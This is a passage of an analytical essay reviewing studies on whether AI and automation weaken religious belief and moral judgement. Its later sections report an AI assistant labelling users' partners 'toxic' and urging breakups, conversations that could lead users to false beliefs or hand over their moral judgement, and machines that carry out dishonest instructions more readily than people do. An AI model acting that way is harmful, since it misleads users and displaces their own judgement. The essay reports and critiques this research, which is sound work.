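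In August 2023, Jackson and colleagues published four correlational studies and an experiment testing the idea. Their data on countries end in 2019 and their data on individuals in 2020, so most of the evidence concerns factory robots and programming jobs and predates people asking chatbots about God.

### Factory robots and the importance of religion

For the widest comparison, the team combined counts of industrial robots in 68 countries with Gallup polls from 2006 to 2019, in which about 2 million people were asked whether religion was an important part of their daily lives. Religiosity fell by about 3 percent per decade in countries with robot counts one standard deviation above the average, and hardly changed in countries with few robots.

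Countries with many robots also tend to be rich, and according to a well-known rival theory, people need religion less as their lives become more secure. Jackson and colleagues therefore adjusted for income per head, population, mobile phones, access to electricity, and attitudes to issues such as divorce and abortion. Robots still predicted religious decline, while phones and electricity did not. But only 49 of the countries had data on those attitudes, and no set of adjustments can cover every difference between countries like Germany and Pakistan. Countries with many robots may simply be further along in the 250-year process that Stolz and colleagues describe. Industrial robots came too late to have started that process, though they might have sped it up.

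The team then looked within the United States, where regions differ less from each other than countries do. Across 110 metropolitan areas, religion lost importance faster between 2008 and 2016 where the number of industrial robots grew faster between 2010 and 2015. This pattern was about as strong as the one across countries. But growth rate is an odd measure of exposure to robots. A town that goes from 30 robots to 40 has a higher growth rate than a car-making city that goes from 10,000 to 11,000, even though far more people in the city work beside a robot.

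Gallup also interviewed different people each year, so these figures cannot show that anybody lost faith. As the example of the three generations showed, cohort replacement alone could lower religiosity by more than 3 percent in a decade. If robots contribute to the decline, they might do so by changing what parents teach their children. Jackson and colleagues propose a different process, in which an adult sees what machines can do and comes to rely less on God.

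### Programmers in New Zealand

A long-running survey in New Zealand questions the same people repeatedly, so researchers can track changes in individuals. Between 2009 and 2020, 69,021 people took part at least once, and 46,680 of them reported their religion more than once. Jackson and colleagues compared participants' answers to the question "Do you believe in a God?" with their jobs.

The survey did not record who used AI at work, so the team used an American database's ratings of how important programming is in each occupation. A web developer in 2009 therefore counted as highly exposed to AI, though he probably wrote all his code by hand. A delivery driver whose work was assigned by an algorithm all day would have counted as barely exposed. The study is therefore better evidence about software workers than about people who use AI in their jobs.

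People in programming jobs were less likely to believe in God, even after the team adjusted for age, gender, income, political views and the importance of other sciences in their work. People in medical jobs were more likely to believe, so a scientific education is not the whole explanation. In another supporting study by the same team, people saw programming as concerned with how things function rather than why they exist, and so as less likely to inspire devotion, which suggests one reason why programmers differ. That could have been just as true of programming before anyone used AI.

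The most quoted figure from the paper is that people whose jobs were one standard deviation above the average in exposure to AI were 45 percent less likely to believe in God. Chicago Booth's *Where AI Thrives, Religion May Struggle*, an article from the lead author's business school, repeats it. But the figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.55, which means that the odds of believing (the number of believers divided by the number of unbelievers) were 45 percent lower. If 50 in every 100 people with average exposure believe, their odds are 1. Odds of 0.55 correspond to about 35 believers in every 100, so the more exposed people are 29 percent less likely to believe. If 80 in every 100 people with average exposure believe, the same odds ratio gives about 69 among the more exposed, who are then only 14 percent less likely to believe.

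Most of this gap is between different people, and unbelievers may be drawn to programming in the first place. Jackson and colleagues tested whether the same person changes by examining the 5,542 people who had answered at least six times. When a person's exposure rose, the odds ratio for believing in God was 0.98, which is equivalent to a fall from 50 percent to about 49.5 percent. This is not quite comparable with the 0.55 figure, which comes from a different model. In the smaller group, the odds ratio between people was 0.93, so the gap between people was also smaller, but still more than three times as large as the change within them.

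Exposure scores were assigned by occupation, so a person's score could change only if she changed occupations. A librarian who retrained as a web developer also got new colleagues and perhaps moved to a city, and either might have affected her beliefs. The researchers found that people's earlier jobs predicted their later unbelief, which makes it less likely that they changed jobs because they had already lost their faith, but this finding does not separate the effect of the software from the effects of everything else that came with the job.

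### A plant in Indonesia and an experiment

The fourth study followed 238 employees, most of them Muslim, for three weeks at an Indonesian food-processing plant that was introducing AI. Employees who had worked with AI more often in the first week were less religious in the second, even after the researchers controlled for how religious they had been at the start.

But the two questionnaires measured different things. The first asked about general commitments, such as trying to live by one's religious beliefs. The second asked how important God and prayer had been over the past week, and how often the employee had prayed, read scripture or attended services. The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't measure a decline. An employee who spent the week learning to use a new system may have had less time to think about God without any change in her convictions.

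In the experiment, 1,371 people read three short texts. Half read about ChatGPT, AI-generated X-rays and internet-connected farming. The others read about a brain area involved in sign language, the link between vitamin D and skin cancer, and photosynthesis. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that each text strengthened their religious conviction and made them feel closer to God. The AI group's ratings were 0.71 points lower on average, and about one point lower among religious participants.

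The gap between the two groups may not be a reduction in religious conviction, which is how Jackson and colleagues describe it. They did not measure anyone's conviction before the reading, and both statements were only about whether it had grown. A believer who reads about photosynthesis may marvel at creation and agree that she feels closer to God. If she reads about ChatGPT instead, she may feel nothing either way and disagree. Those answers would produce the gap without her faith having weakened. A third group that read about something unrelated to science or religion would have helped, as would a question about whether the text had weakened participants' faith.

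The paper's title says that exposure to automation "explains" religious declines. Statisticians often use the word for an association, but most readers will take it to mean a cause. Big Think's *A surprising explanation for the global decline of religion* went further, saying that the researchers had "conducted four experiments" and counting the comparison of countries as the first. Only the study with the three texts was an experiment, and it recorded what people felt just after reading a few paragraphs. The other four studies make it plausible that automation plays some part, probably a small one.

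Recent American figures are inconclusive. The pause in religious decline since 2019 coincided with the rapid spread of AI, which is evidence against a large and rapid effect. But an effect of 3 percent a decade would have produced a fall of only about two percent since 2019, which a survey could easily miss.

### Whether anyone noticed

Even if automation does reduce religiosity, these studies are not evidence that it does so unnoticed. Participants in the experiment judged how a text had influenced their own faith, so anyone who reported weaker conviction had noticed the change. The method could not detect a loss that participants were unaware of, because they would have reported no change.

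Some believers seem to anticipate the change. In another supporting study, religious people expected to become less religious if they took a job in AI than if they took one in medicine. But people may foresee a change when a researcher asks about it and still not notice it when it happens to them. Jackson and colleagues leave open how far people in automated workplaces consciously decide to give up their faith.

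The New Zealand survey could help answer that. About 17 percent of participants changed their answer about God at least once, and the researchers still have the earlier answers. They could ask these people whether they believed in God ten years ago. If many who once answered yes now said they had never believed, the researchers would have found an unnoticed loss that passes Papworth's test.

Under this hypothesis, the loss could be hard to notice. A farmer who used to pray for rain might start checking the forecast on his phone. He then has fewer occasions to pray, and after some years he prays only at funerals, without ever having decided to pray less. He would still tell a pollster that he believes in God. To detect this change, researchers would have to ask people when and why they pray, and ask again years later.

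### Robot preachers

A few religious communities have used robots as preachers. In 2017 a Lutheran church in Wittenberg installed a robot that read blessings in five languages, and in 2019 the Kodaiji temple in Kyoto introduced Mindar, an android built to look like the Buddhist deity of mercy. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues expected such machines to fail because they sacrifice nothing for what they teach. Preachers, like parents, are more convincing when they make such sacrifices, as a celibate monk does. This is almost the opposite of the explanation in their automation paper, in which people lose faith because machines seem so powerful.

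At Kodaiji, the researchers paid 398 visitors 1,000 yen each (about $8) to complete a survey and invited them to donate some of it to the temple. Sixty-eight percent of those who had just heard Mindar donated, compared with 80 percent of those who had heard a human priest. However, the researchers had not assigned visitors to a preacher at random, and 39 percent of Mindar's listeners believed in God, compared with 62 percent of the priest's. The difference in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The two preachers also gave different sermons.

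The strongest field evidence comes from a Taoist temple in Singapore, where researchers randomly chose which days a robot or a human would preach the same sermon from the *Tao Te Ching*. Among 239 visitors, those who heard the robot donated less, were less willing to hand out flyers for the temple, and found both the preacher and the temple less credible. Because the researchers randomised days rather than people and the study lasted only two weeks, a few unusual days could have influenced the result.

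In an online study, 274 American Christians read a sermon and imagined hearing it at their own place of worship. One of the researchers had written the sermon, but half the participants believed an AI had. Those participants rated their likely commitment at 5.4 out of 10, compared with 6.4 among people who thought a preacher had written it.

The words were identical, so the drop came entirely from what people believed about the author. If a pastor reads out an AI's sermon without disclosing its source, this effect should disappear, at least until someone finds out. The study cannot show whether the congregation would lose something else, and donations and flyers are weak measures of belief. Jackson also told ZME Science, in *Researchers tried out AI preachers and it didn't go so well*, that the results might not hold in cultures with other attitudes to robots or religious authorities.

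### Asking a chatbot about God

Most people who consult a machine about religion do so on a phone, not in a temple. Most Americans disapprove of the idea when asked about it in general. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults from June 2025, in which 73 percent said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. By contrast, 74 percent accepted at least a small role for AI in forecasting the weather, and 46 percent accepted it for mental health support.

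In their automation paper, Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that people also turn to religion for moral guidance and a sense of purpose, and may continue to do so after handing practical tasks to machines. Hardly anyone now minds a computer forecasting the weather, which was once a shaman's job, but more people would mind a computer giving advice about God.

Some people still seek spiritual advice from AI. The research firm Barna surveyed 1,514 American adults online in November 2025, in partnership with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. Gloo's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority in Americans' Lives* reports that nearly one in three adults, and two in five younger adults, considered spiritual advice from AI as trustworthy as a pastor's. Roughly four in ten practising Christians said that AI had helped them with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth. Gloo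 has a commercial interest in the subject, and Barna recruited its sample by quotas, whereas Pew drew its sample at random. Still, the 27 percent of Pew's respondents who did not rule out AI as a religious adviser are not far from Barna's one in three.

None of this amounts to a decline in religion. A woman who asks a chatbot to explain a psalm may end up reading more of the Bible. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* also found that large majorities of the same Christians were concerned that AI would misinterpret scripture, replace God or undermine spiritual leaders. They are watching for these dangers, though they may be wrong about them.

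Clergy may find the change harder to see. Barna observes that people often ask AI about scripture, relationships and personal struggles before they ask a pastor. If the chatbot's answer satisfies them, some will never take those questions to the pastor, who has no way of counting them and might conclude that the congregation has fewer doubts than it used to.

In January 2025, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It warned that people who have drifted from God might look to AI for meaning, and called it idolatry to put something human-made in God's place. It added that AI could be more seductive than the idols of the Bible, which have mouths but cannot speak.

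Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he signed on 15 May 2026, is about AI. The next day, the Vatican announced that he had set up a study group on the technology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope creates group to study artificial intelligence* (2026). According to Axios' summary of the encyclical, *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), Leo fears that the race to build AI could become a new Tower of Babel, which concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. These documents are judgements about how people should live, not measurements of what AI does to faith. They make it unlikely that Catholics would lose their religion to AI without anyone warning of it, although people who have already drifted away are the least likely to hear the warning.

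### Advice that leaves religion out

Few people would notice if a chatbot didn't mention prayer. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes the results of three studies of how AI models handle faith, released in May 2026 by researchers from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, all universities with religious ties. The researchers asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect religion to come up in answers to various personal and moral questions, and compared their expectations with how often AI models mentioned it.

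| Subject of the question | People expected religion (percent) | AI models mentioned it (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59 | 16 |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55 | 10 |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45 | 5 |

The gap is wide, but the two columns measure different things. If 45 percent of people expected religion in the answer to each ethics question, a model that always did what the majority expected would never mention it, and the table would show a gap of 45 points. On grief, however, most people do expect religion, so a model following the same rule would mention it often, which makes the figure of 16 percent harder to defend.

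The models seem to leave religion out mainly when nobody has brought it up. David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young, said that the models encourage people to talk to parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not to "a pastor, a rabbi, an imam, or a spiritual leader." A simple preference for unbelief does not explain this pattern. When the researchers asked about converting to a religion, the models favoured Catholicism, Sikhism and the Baha'i faith, and were biased against atheism and agnosticism as well as Jehovah's Witnesses.

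In the invented hospital, a man waiting in the corridor while his wife is dying might ask his phone how to get through the night. The reply is kind and sensible, and suggests that he call a friend. A churchgoer might wonder why prayer was left out, but a man who grew up without religion would have no reason to. Whether he has missed anything depends on whom he would have asked without a phone, since a friend with no religion wouldn't have mentioned prayer either.

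The researchers argue that models should recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. This is difficult because a model that brings up God unasked may seem to be preaching. So far the studies have compared the models' answers with what people expect, but have not followed the people who receive them. To learn whether the omissions weaken anyone's faith, researchers would have to give some users a model that mentions religion where most people expect it, and others an ordinary model. A year later, they would have to ask both groups how often they pray and whether they think that has changed.

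## What happens to moral judgement when machines take over decisions

A person who asks a machine for advice still has to decide what to do. When the machine makes the decision, people risk losing their skill at moral judgement. The philosopher Shannon Vallor described this risk as "moral deskilling" in a 2015 paper. She borrowed the term from sociologists of work, who had used "deskilling" for the loss of skill among machinists and other craftsmen after factories automated their jobs.

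### Losing judgement through lack of practice

Vallor thinks people learn moral judgement much as they learn other skills. They need good examples, some motivation, the intellectual and emotional capacity to learn, and enough opportunities to practise. Automation can take away those opportunities. *Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) quotes her view that soldiers cannot acquire courage or discipline in a classroom or a simulator, because success and failure have lifelong moral consequences only in war. If machines do the fighting, soldiers may never acquire these virtues.

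Vallor rejects the answer an army might give, that humans will still supervise the machines. She argues that a supervisor needs more experience and practical wisdom than whoever they supervise, and that an officer who has never fought would have little to offer.

Hovd illustrates what could be lost with a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. In 2004, Scharre's sniper team was hiding near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of five or six came up the trail with some goats. She was there to spot the team for Taliban fighters, which made her a lawful target under the laws of war. When the soldiers later discussed the failed mission, nobody mentioned shooting her, because they all knew it would have been wrong. An operator who has only ever seen people as labelled shapes on a screen might not find this as obvious.

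Moral skill includes noticing what matters in a situation, so people who lose it may also be less able to notice the loss. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, compares moral deskilling with flying. He says pilots use the autopilot for the uneventful parts of a flight but handle takeoff and landing themselves, so that they can still take over in an emergency. He warns that if people hand complex decisions to AI and the skills for making them become rare, very few people may be able to tell when the AI is making mistakes.

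Moral deskilling might be harder to detect than the loss of a technical skill. A pilot who is out of practice will soon find out from a rough landing, but a doctor whose sense of fairness has weakened may get no such warning.

### Where people learn to judge

Hovd doubts that people need experience of war to judge what is right in war. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed Vietnamese villagers. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the advancing troops and fleeing villagers. Vallor cites him as a model of military virtue. Hovd points out that Thompson had been a boy scout and an active churchgoer, and that his family had denounced racism in the Georgia of his childhood. If Thompson could bring moral judgement from civilian life into a war, someone like him could presumably bring it to the supervision of autonomous weapons.

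Hovd adds that most soldiers see too little combat to form moral habits from it alone. And if only people with experience of war could judge how an army behaves, elected civilians would have no basis for overseeing one.

This is a good objection as long as machines take over only one part of life. A nurse who never decides who gets a bed still has to be fair to her children and colleagues. But if she also asks a chatbot who was right in every family quarrel, she gets less practice at home too.

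Hovd thinks deskilling is more likely to come from changes in institutions than from changes in people's character. He draws a comparison with American college basketball, which banned dunking from 1967 to 1976, allegedly because the player Lew Alcindor was so good at it. Players who relied on the dunk became less effective, although their bodies and training had not changed. Hovd thinks the moral skill of soldiers likewise depends on the ranks, rules and equipment through which they act. He sees little wrong with moving ethical knowledge from professionals' heads into procedures and technology, as long as the institution as a whole keeps it.

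In the invented hospital, a doctor on the old committee who thought a family had been treated unfairly could say so to colleagues with the power to change the decision. Her successor may be just as perceptive but has no meeting where she can raise such concerns. A researcher who tested both doctors' judgement would find no difference, even though the hospital had become worse at correcting unfair decisions.

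### Practising with a machine

Machines might also improve people's judgement, as Vallor allowed. Green suggests that AI could filter out distractions and draw people's attention to ethical issues they would otherwise miss. *Against Moral Deference*, Yang's 2026 article in an undergraduate philosophy journal, argues that people could learn whenever their judgement differs from the machine's. Machines would also do the tiring routine work and leave people free for harder moral reasoning.

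Yang's argument depends on people keeping the final say. He expects them to, because a machine that cannot perceive what matters morally cannot bear responsibility, so handing responsibility to it would be pointless. But people may hand over decisions to avoid thinking about them. The members of the invented committee, for example, hated their meetings and would have welcomed any excuse to stop.

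Also, disagreeing with a machine is useful practice only if the machine is often right. In the experiment with groups of sad and happy faces, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and still picked up its bias.

### When a score replaces a value

People can also keep making decisions themselves but adopt a simpler standard for them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. In Nguyen's (2024) definition, from *Value Capture*, a person starts with values that are rich, subtle or still developing, and an institution or technology offers a simplified version, often a number. That version then comes to dominate her reasoning without being adapted to her circumstances.

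Nguyen describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends skipped the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they had never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

His better evidence comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News & World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants often visited them, read about their missions and asked themselves what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Some schools specialised in research and others in serving poor communities. After the rankings appeared, most students in the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder examined wanted to get into the "best" school and relied on the rankings to identify it.

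Some of these students had a practical reason to follow the rankings, since employers cared about them too. Nguyen does not count this as value capture, nor does he count deans who chased a higher rank only to keep donors and applicants. He also accepts using a score as a rough guide if people regularly ask whether it still serves what they care about. But he has heard many people say that they bought a Fitbit to become healthier or happier and realised years later that they had forgotten that goal.

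Application capture, as Nguyen calls it, is the kind of value capture that is easiest to miss. A professor who says all her life that she cares about truth and wisdom may gradually come to judge her own articles by how often other academics cite them. She would still give the same answer in every survey of her values. Likewise, the staff of the invented hospital might sincerely say that every patient matters equally, and mean that the software scores every patient with the same formula.

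In a separate paper, "Value Collapse", Nguyen describes how a very explicit measure can also limit what people notice. People pay attention to what they value, and when a measure is precise, they know exactly what they can ignore. A teacher who watches her pupils' grades may overlook a boy's curiosity, and so never see what the grades leave out. If this is right, people will find it hard to check whether a score still serves their values, because the score influences what they notice.

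Neither process requires AI. Nguyen's examples are step counts, citation rates and rankings, and he presents value collapse as a possibility he is still exploring. AI could make both more common by making it easy to score things that nobody used to measure.

### Other ways technology changes morals

"Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change" (2023), by John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, classifies the ways technology changes moral beliefs and practices. Some technologies give people new options, and so new moral decisions, as dialysis did in Seattle. Others change how much effort a decision takes. The invented hospital's software ranks patients in seconds, whereas the committee needed a whole evening.

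Technology can also create new relationships, such as one between a lonely patient and a chatbot. It can change what people expect of each other and shift power between them. When the hospital buys its software, the managers who choose the settings gain power over a decision that doctors used to make. Finally, technology can change how people perceive a situation, for example when nurses who work from a ranked list start to think of patients as scores.

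The classification covers gains as well as losses. A camera that reveals cruelty in a slaughterhouse also changes what people perceive, and may lead them to ask a moral question for the first time.

### A culture that needs people less

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) that a society could drift away from its members' values even if the members kept them. They think institutions have served people partly because they needed people, as governments needed soldiers and taxpayers and companies needed workers. Culture also depended on people, who made songs, stories and customs and passed on the ones they cared about. If AI systems produce most culture and increasingly exchange ideas with each other, ideas could spread whether or not they are good for people.

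This argument is about influence more than skill. People might judge as well as ever but find that their judgement makes little difference to what their society does. No single step has to alarm anyone, because each machine that replaces a person may be cheaper or better.

In *Who's in Charge?*, which shares two co-authors with Kulveit's paper, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) expect an earlier stage in which people who use AI assistants outcompete people who work alone. If the assisted work reflects its makers' values less well, culture could drift even though a human approved each piece of work. The writers who preferred an AI's version of their opinions, despite objecting to its distortions, did something similar on a small scale.

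Kulveit and colleagues make an argument about incentives and offer no measurements. Much depends on whether people keep the power to reject what machines produce. An audience that dislikes AI-written songs can stop listening to them as long as it has money and an alternative. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose this influence once nobody needs their labour.

### A model of AI that enforces cooperation

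AI might weaken morality even if it makes people behave better. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, show how this could happen in a mathematical model based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two strangers each choose whether to cooperate. In their example, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person earns 0 and the other earns 5.

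The population contains two types of people. Selfish people care only about their earnings, so they never cooperate by choice. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction, worth 3 to them, when both sides cooperate. So they prefer mutual cooperation (3 + 3 = 6) to cheating a cooperative partner (5), but they don't want to be the only one cooperating. With these numbers, they cooperate if they think the other person is at least 50 percent likely to cooperate.

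Nobody can see which type a stranger is. If 40 percent of people are conditional cooperators, even they will refuse to cooperate because the chance of meeting another is too low, and everyone will earn 1.

Now suppose people act through AI agents, and each person can choose either a "moral" AI that always cooperates or an ordinary one that does whatever its user wants. Each side can see the other's choice. A conditional cooperator who meets someone with a moral AI knows it is safe to cooperate, and does so. Selfish people keep the ordinary AI and cheat.

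The table applies Ao and Wu's formulas to these numbers. The rows follow the population as conditional cooperators become rarer.

| Conditional cooperators (percent of population) | People using moral AI (percent of population) | Average earnings of conditional cooperators | Average earnings of selfish people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30 | 16 | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.98 | 1.16 |
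| 16.7 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first both types earn more than the 1 they earned without AI, but selfish people gain more. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls, and fewer people want a moral AI because they are less likely to meet someone who will cooperate in return. When the share reaches 16.7 percent, nobody uses a moral AI. Everyone earns 1 again, but the society has lost more than half of its conditional cooperators.

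In the model, selfish people replace cooperative ones without any individual becoming less moral, much as unbelievers replaced believers in the example of the three generations.

The result depends on several assumptions. People meet at random and cannot refuse to deal with each other. The moral AI cooperates even with someone who is visibly free to cheat. Only money determines which type spreads, so the satisfaction cooperators get from cooperating does not help their type survive. In real life, parents who value cooperation may teach it to their children even if it costs the family money.

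When people in Ao and Wu's model can refuse to interact, the decline can disappear. In one possible outcome, everyone uses a moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't. Selfish people then have to use one too if they want partners, so everybody earns 3 and neither type has an advantage. But the same rules allow outcomes in which selfish people still do better, and the model does not predict which outcome a society would reach.

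Ao and Wu also examine less reliable moral AI. If people could see a stranger's AI only half the time, it would be less useful, and people would stop using it once conditional cooperators had fallen to a third of the population. A moral AI that failed to restrain its user one time in ten would do slightly more damage than a perfect one, because it would stay attractive until conditional cooperators had fallen further, to about 15.5 percent of the population. Ao and Wu have no data on whether any of this happens.

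### Whether people behave worse

People who say AI is eroding morality may mean that people behave worse, care less, or can no longer tell right from wrong, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The best evidence on behaviour comes from experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in 2025. Participants saw die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95 percent were honest. Others had a machine report for them. When they had to write a rule for what the machine should report for each roll, about three-quarters were honest. When they only had to set a dial between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit", 12 to 16 percent were.

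Ao and Wu note in their summary of the work that people also asked for more dishonesty when they could choose examples for the machine to learn from. Machines carried out fully dishonest instructions much more often than human assistants did. But when participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not always ask a machine to cheat more than they asked a person to. The danger therefore comes partly from delegating at all and partly from having an assistant that rarely refuses.

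These participants still had their moral judgement. Someone who turns a dial towards profit but would not write "if the die shows one, report six" probably knows that the rule is a lie. The experiments show that delegation can make it easier for people to act against their values. Each person took part only briefly, so the experiments did not test whether people who delegate for years come to see nothing wrong with it.

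### Whether people care less

In 2022, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues reported eight studies of how people react to gender discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and less inclined to hold the company responsible. This was mainly because they thought an algorithm was less likely to be motivated by prejudice.

This reaction is partly reasonable, because an algorithm does not despise women and people are usually angrier about an insult than an accident. But a woman turned down for a job because of her sex loses just as much whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, and the company chose the algorithm. One finding was that people were also less likely to consider the company legally liable, and the algorithm's lack of malice does less to justify that.

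Bigman and colleagues compared reactions to discrimination by people and by algorithms. They did not follow anyone over time, so they did not show that living with algorithms makes people care less about discrimination. But if companies make more of their decisions by algorithm, public anger could fall without anyone's attitude to discrimination changing. In the invented hospital, relatives who would have been furious with a doctor for giving too low a rank to patients who live alone might treat the same ranking by software as a technical fault.

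### Asking Claude who is right

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with the consumer version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to look for people handing over their moral judgement. The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025, and the researchers used software that kept the conversations private.

They wanted to know whether Claude might lead users to believe false things, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so they mostly measured the potential for these outcomes. For value judgements, they rated this potential in each conversation from none to severe. In a moderate case, a user might treat Claude as the arbiter of right and wrong, with requests such as "tell me if I'm a good person". In a severe case, the user systematically hands over moral judgement and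 might say "I only trust your ethical guidance".

Severe cases were rare, occurring in between one in 10,000 and about one in 1,300 conversations. Sharma and colleagues also grouped and summarised 7,883 conversations that were moderate or severe on this measure, about one in 190 of the whole sample. Most often, users asked Claude to judge the character of someone they knew. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, and users rarely objected.

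Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the riskiest. At least one of the three problems was moderate or severe in about 8 percent of them, compared with less than 1 percent of conversations about software development.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have already made a judgement or done something that was not true to their values, which they often said they regretted. They were above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Those users did not know anything was wrong, so this is some of the most direct evidence that people can be content with a change they would object to if they understood it. However, it concerns beliefs about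 facts rather than the loss of a value.

In the December sample, Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user had clearly made a value judgement that was not her own. They warn that they may have missed some, because they could detect such a case only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common during 2025, especially after May. A shift towards riskier subjects does not fully explain the rise, since the rate also increased within those subjects. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

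Anthropic was studying its own product, and two of the four authors worked there. The company also used Claude to classify the conversations. Sharma and colleagues compared Claude's ratings with human ones and found that more than 95 percent were within one level of each other. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a conversation that a person called moderate and Claude called severe would pass. Outsiders cannot check the conversations, though the researchers published their instructions to Claude so that other companies could repeat the study. The results are not especially flattering to Anthropic, which makes it less likely that the company shaped them to look good.

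The study also doesn't compare its findings with life before chatbots. People have always asked friends, priests and advice columnists whether they were in the wrong, and nobody knows how often they accepted the answer without thinking. A woman who asks Claude whether she treated her sister badly is at least asking a moral question, something the staff of the invented hospital no longer do.

### Whether people can still judge

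Handing over a judgement is different from being unable to make one. Sharma and colleagues chose to measure what happened in each conversation rather than people's abilities. They also point out that losing a skill is not always a problem, such as when people can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. By their definition, such a loss would be a problem if people needed the skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values.

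No published study appears to have followed people's moral skill over years of delegating decisions to machines. Humanising Machine Intelligence's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, which describes a research project linked to the Australian National University, notes that people lose skill at other tasks once machines take them over. It leaves open whether this also happens with moral judgement.

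A suitable study might follow hospitals that introduce ranking software at different times. Every year, researchers would give staff written cases to decide without the software. A few cases would contain a hidden unfairness, such as a rule that puts patients who live alone at a disadvantage. The researchers would count how many staff noticed it without prompting and compare the results with those from hospitals that still had a committee. They would also need to check whether staff who noticed could get the decision changed, since Hovd may be right that this matters more than individual skill.

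Following the same staff would show who lost a skill, but not who never acquired it. Charles Ess, another critic of technological deskilling, describes an extreme case in which people no longer suffer from being unfree because they have forgotten, or never learned, what autonomy was about. To find people who never learned, the researchers would have to retest each year's new recruits after several years of work in a hospital without a committee.

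## Whether an unfelt loss can make a life worse

Suppose a doctor on the invented hospital's committee believed that every family deserved a hearing, and prayed with the chaplain after the hardest meetings. In the twenty years after the software arrives, she slowly stops caring about hearings and stops believing in God. She never thinks about either change, and she enjoys her life just as much as she would have if the committee had survived. Philosophers disagree about whether her life has become worse.

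The argument that the loss hasn't made the doctor's life worse rests on the experience requirement, the principle that only what affects a person's experiences can benefit or harm her. Ben Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016) starts from this principle. The doctor's experiences are no worse than they would have been without the loss, so she is no worse off. By the same argument, if the loss of a value makes nobody's life feel worse, it harms nobody.

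The requirement is attractive because welfare seems to be about how things go for a person from her own point of view. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a seriously ill stranger and hoping that she recovers. Much later she does, but he never hears of it. It would be odd to say that her recovery made his life better.

The requirement doesn't rule out harm to people who suffer from a loss without recognising it, like the lonely relatives in the hospital corridor. It also doesn't imply that only pleasure and pain matter. *Experientialist theories of well-being*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that someone could also value novelty, fulfilment or aesthetic experience. If prayer gave the doctor a sense of awe that she gets from nothing else, losing that awe might make her worse off even if she felt just as much pleasure as before.

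### Losses that the victim never discovers

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argued that what you don't know can hurt you. On his view, a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back suffers a misfortune even if he never finds out. People are unhappy to discover a betrayal, he argued, because it is bad to be betrayed. If betrayal were bad only because its discovery hurts, it would be hard to explain why the discovery hurts.

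However, people are also unhappy to learn of things that did them no harm. A woman who hears about a famine abroad is upset because the famine is bad, but it was not bad for her before she heard of it. Nagel could reply that a secret betrayal, unlike a famine, has no victim other than the person betrayed.

Shelly Kagan's example of the deceived businessman raises the same challenge. The man dies contented, believing that his family loves him, his neighbours respect him and his company is sound. In fact his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him only to get favours, his neighbours wanted his donations, and his business partner was embezzling money. Many philosophers think his life would have been better if his beliefs had been true, even if it had felt the same. Kagan more cautiously suggested that the deception might make the man's life worse without making the man himself worse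 off, because nothing in his mind or body would have been different. On this view, the doctor's loss of faith could still make her worse off, because it is a change in her own mind.

Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974) is the most famous example. Scientists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. You could choose a lifetime of wonderful experiences, and once inside you would think it was all real. Nozick expected most people to refuse, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they are.

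One possible compromise is to count a loss as a harm only if the person could in principle experience it. The Mortality Matters podcast episode *Meaning & Death* uses this test to distinguish a secret betrayal, which the victim could discover, from death, which nobody can experience. Value loss is harder to classify. The doctor could reread her old diaries and see what she used to believe. But if she had lost the concept of grace altogether, she would have to relearn it before she could learn anything from the diaries.

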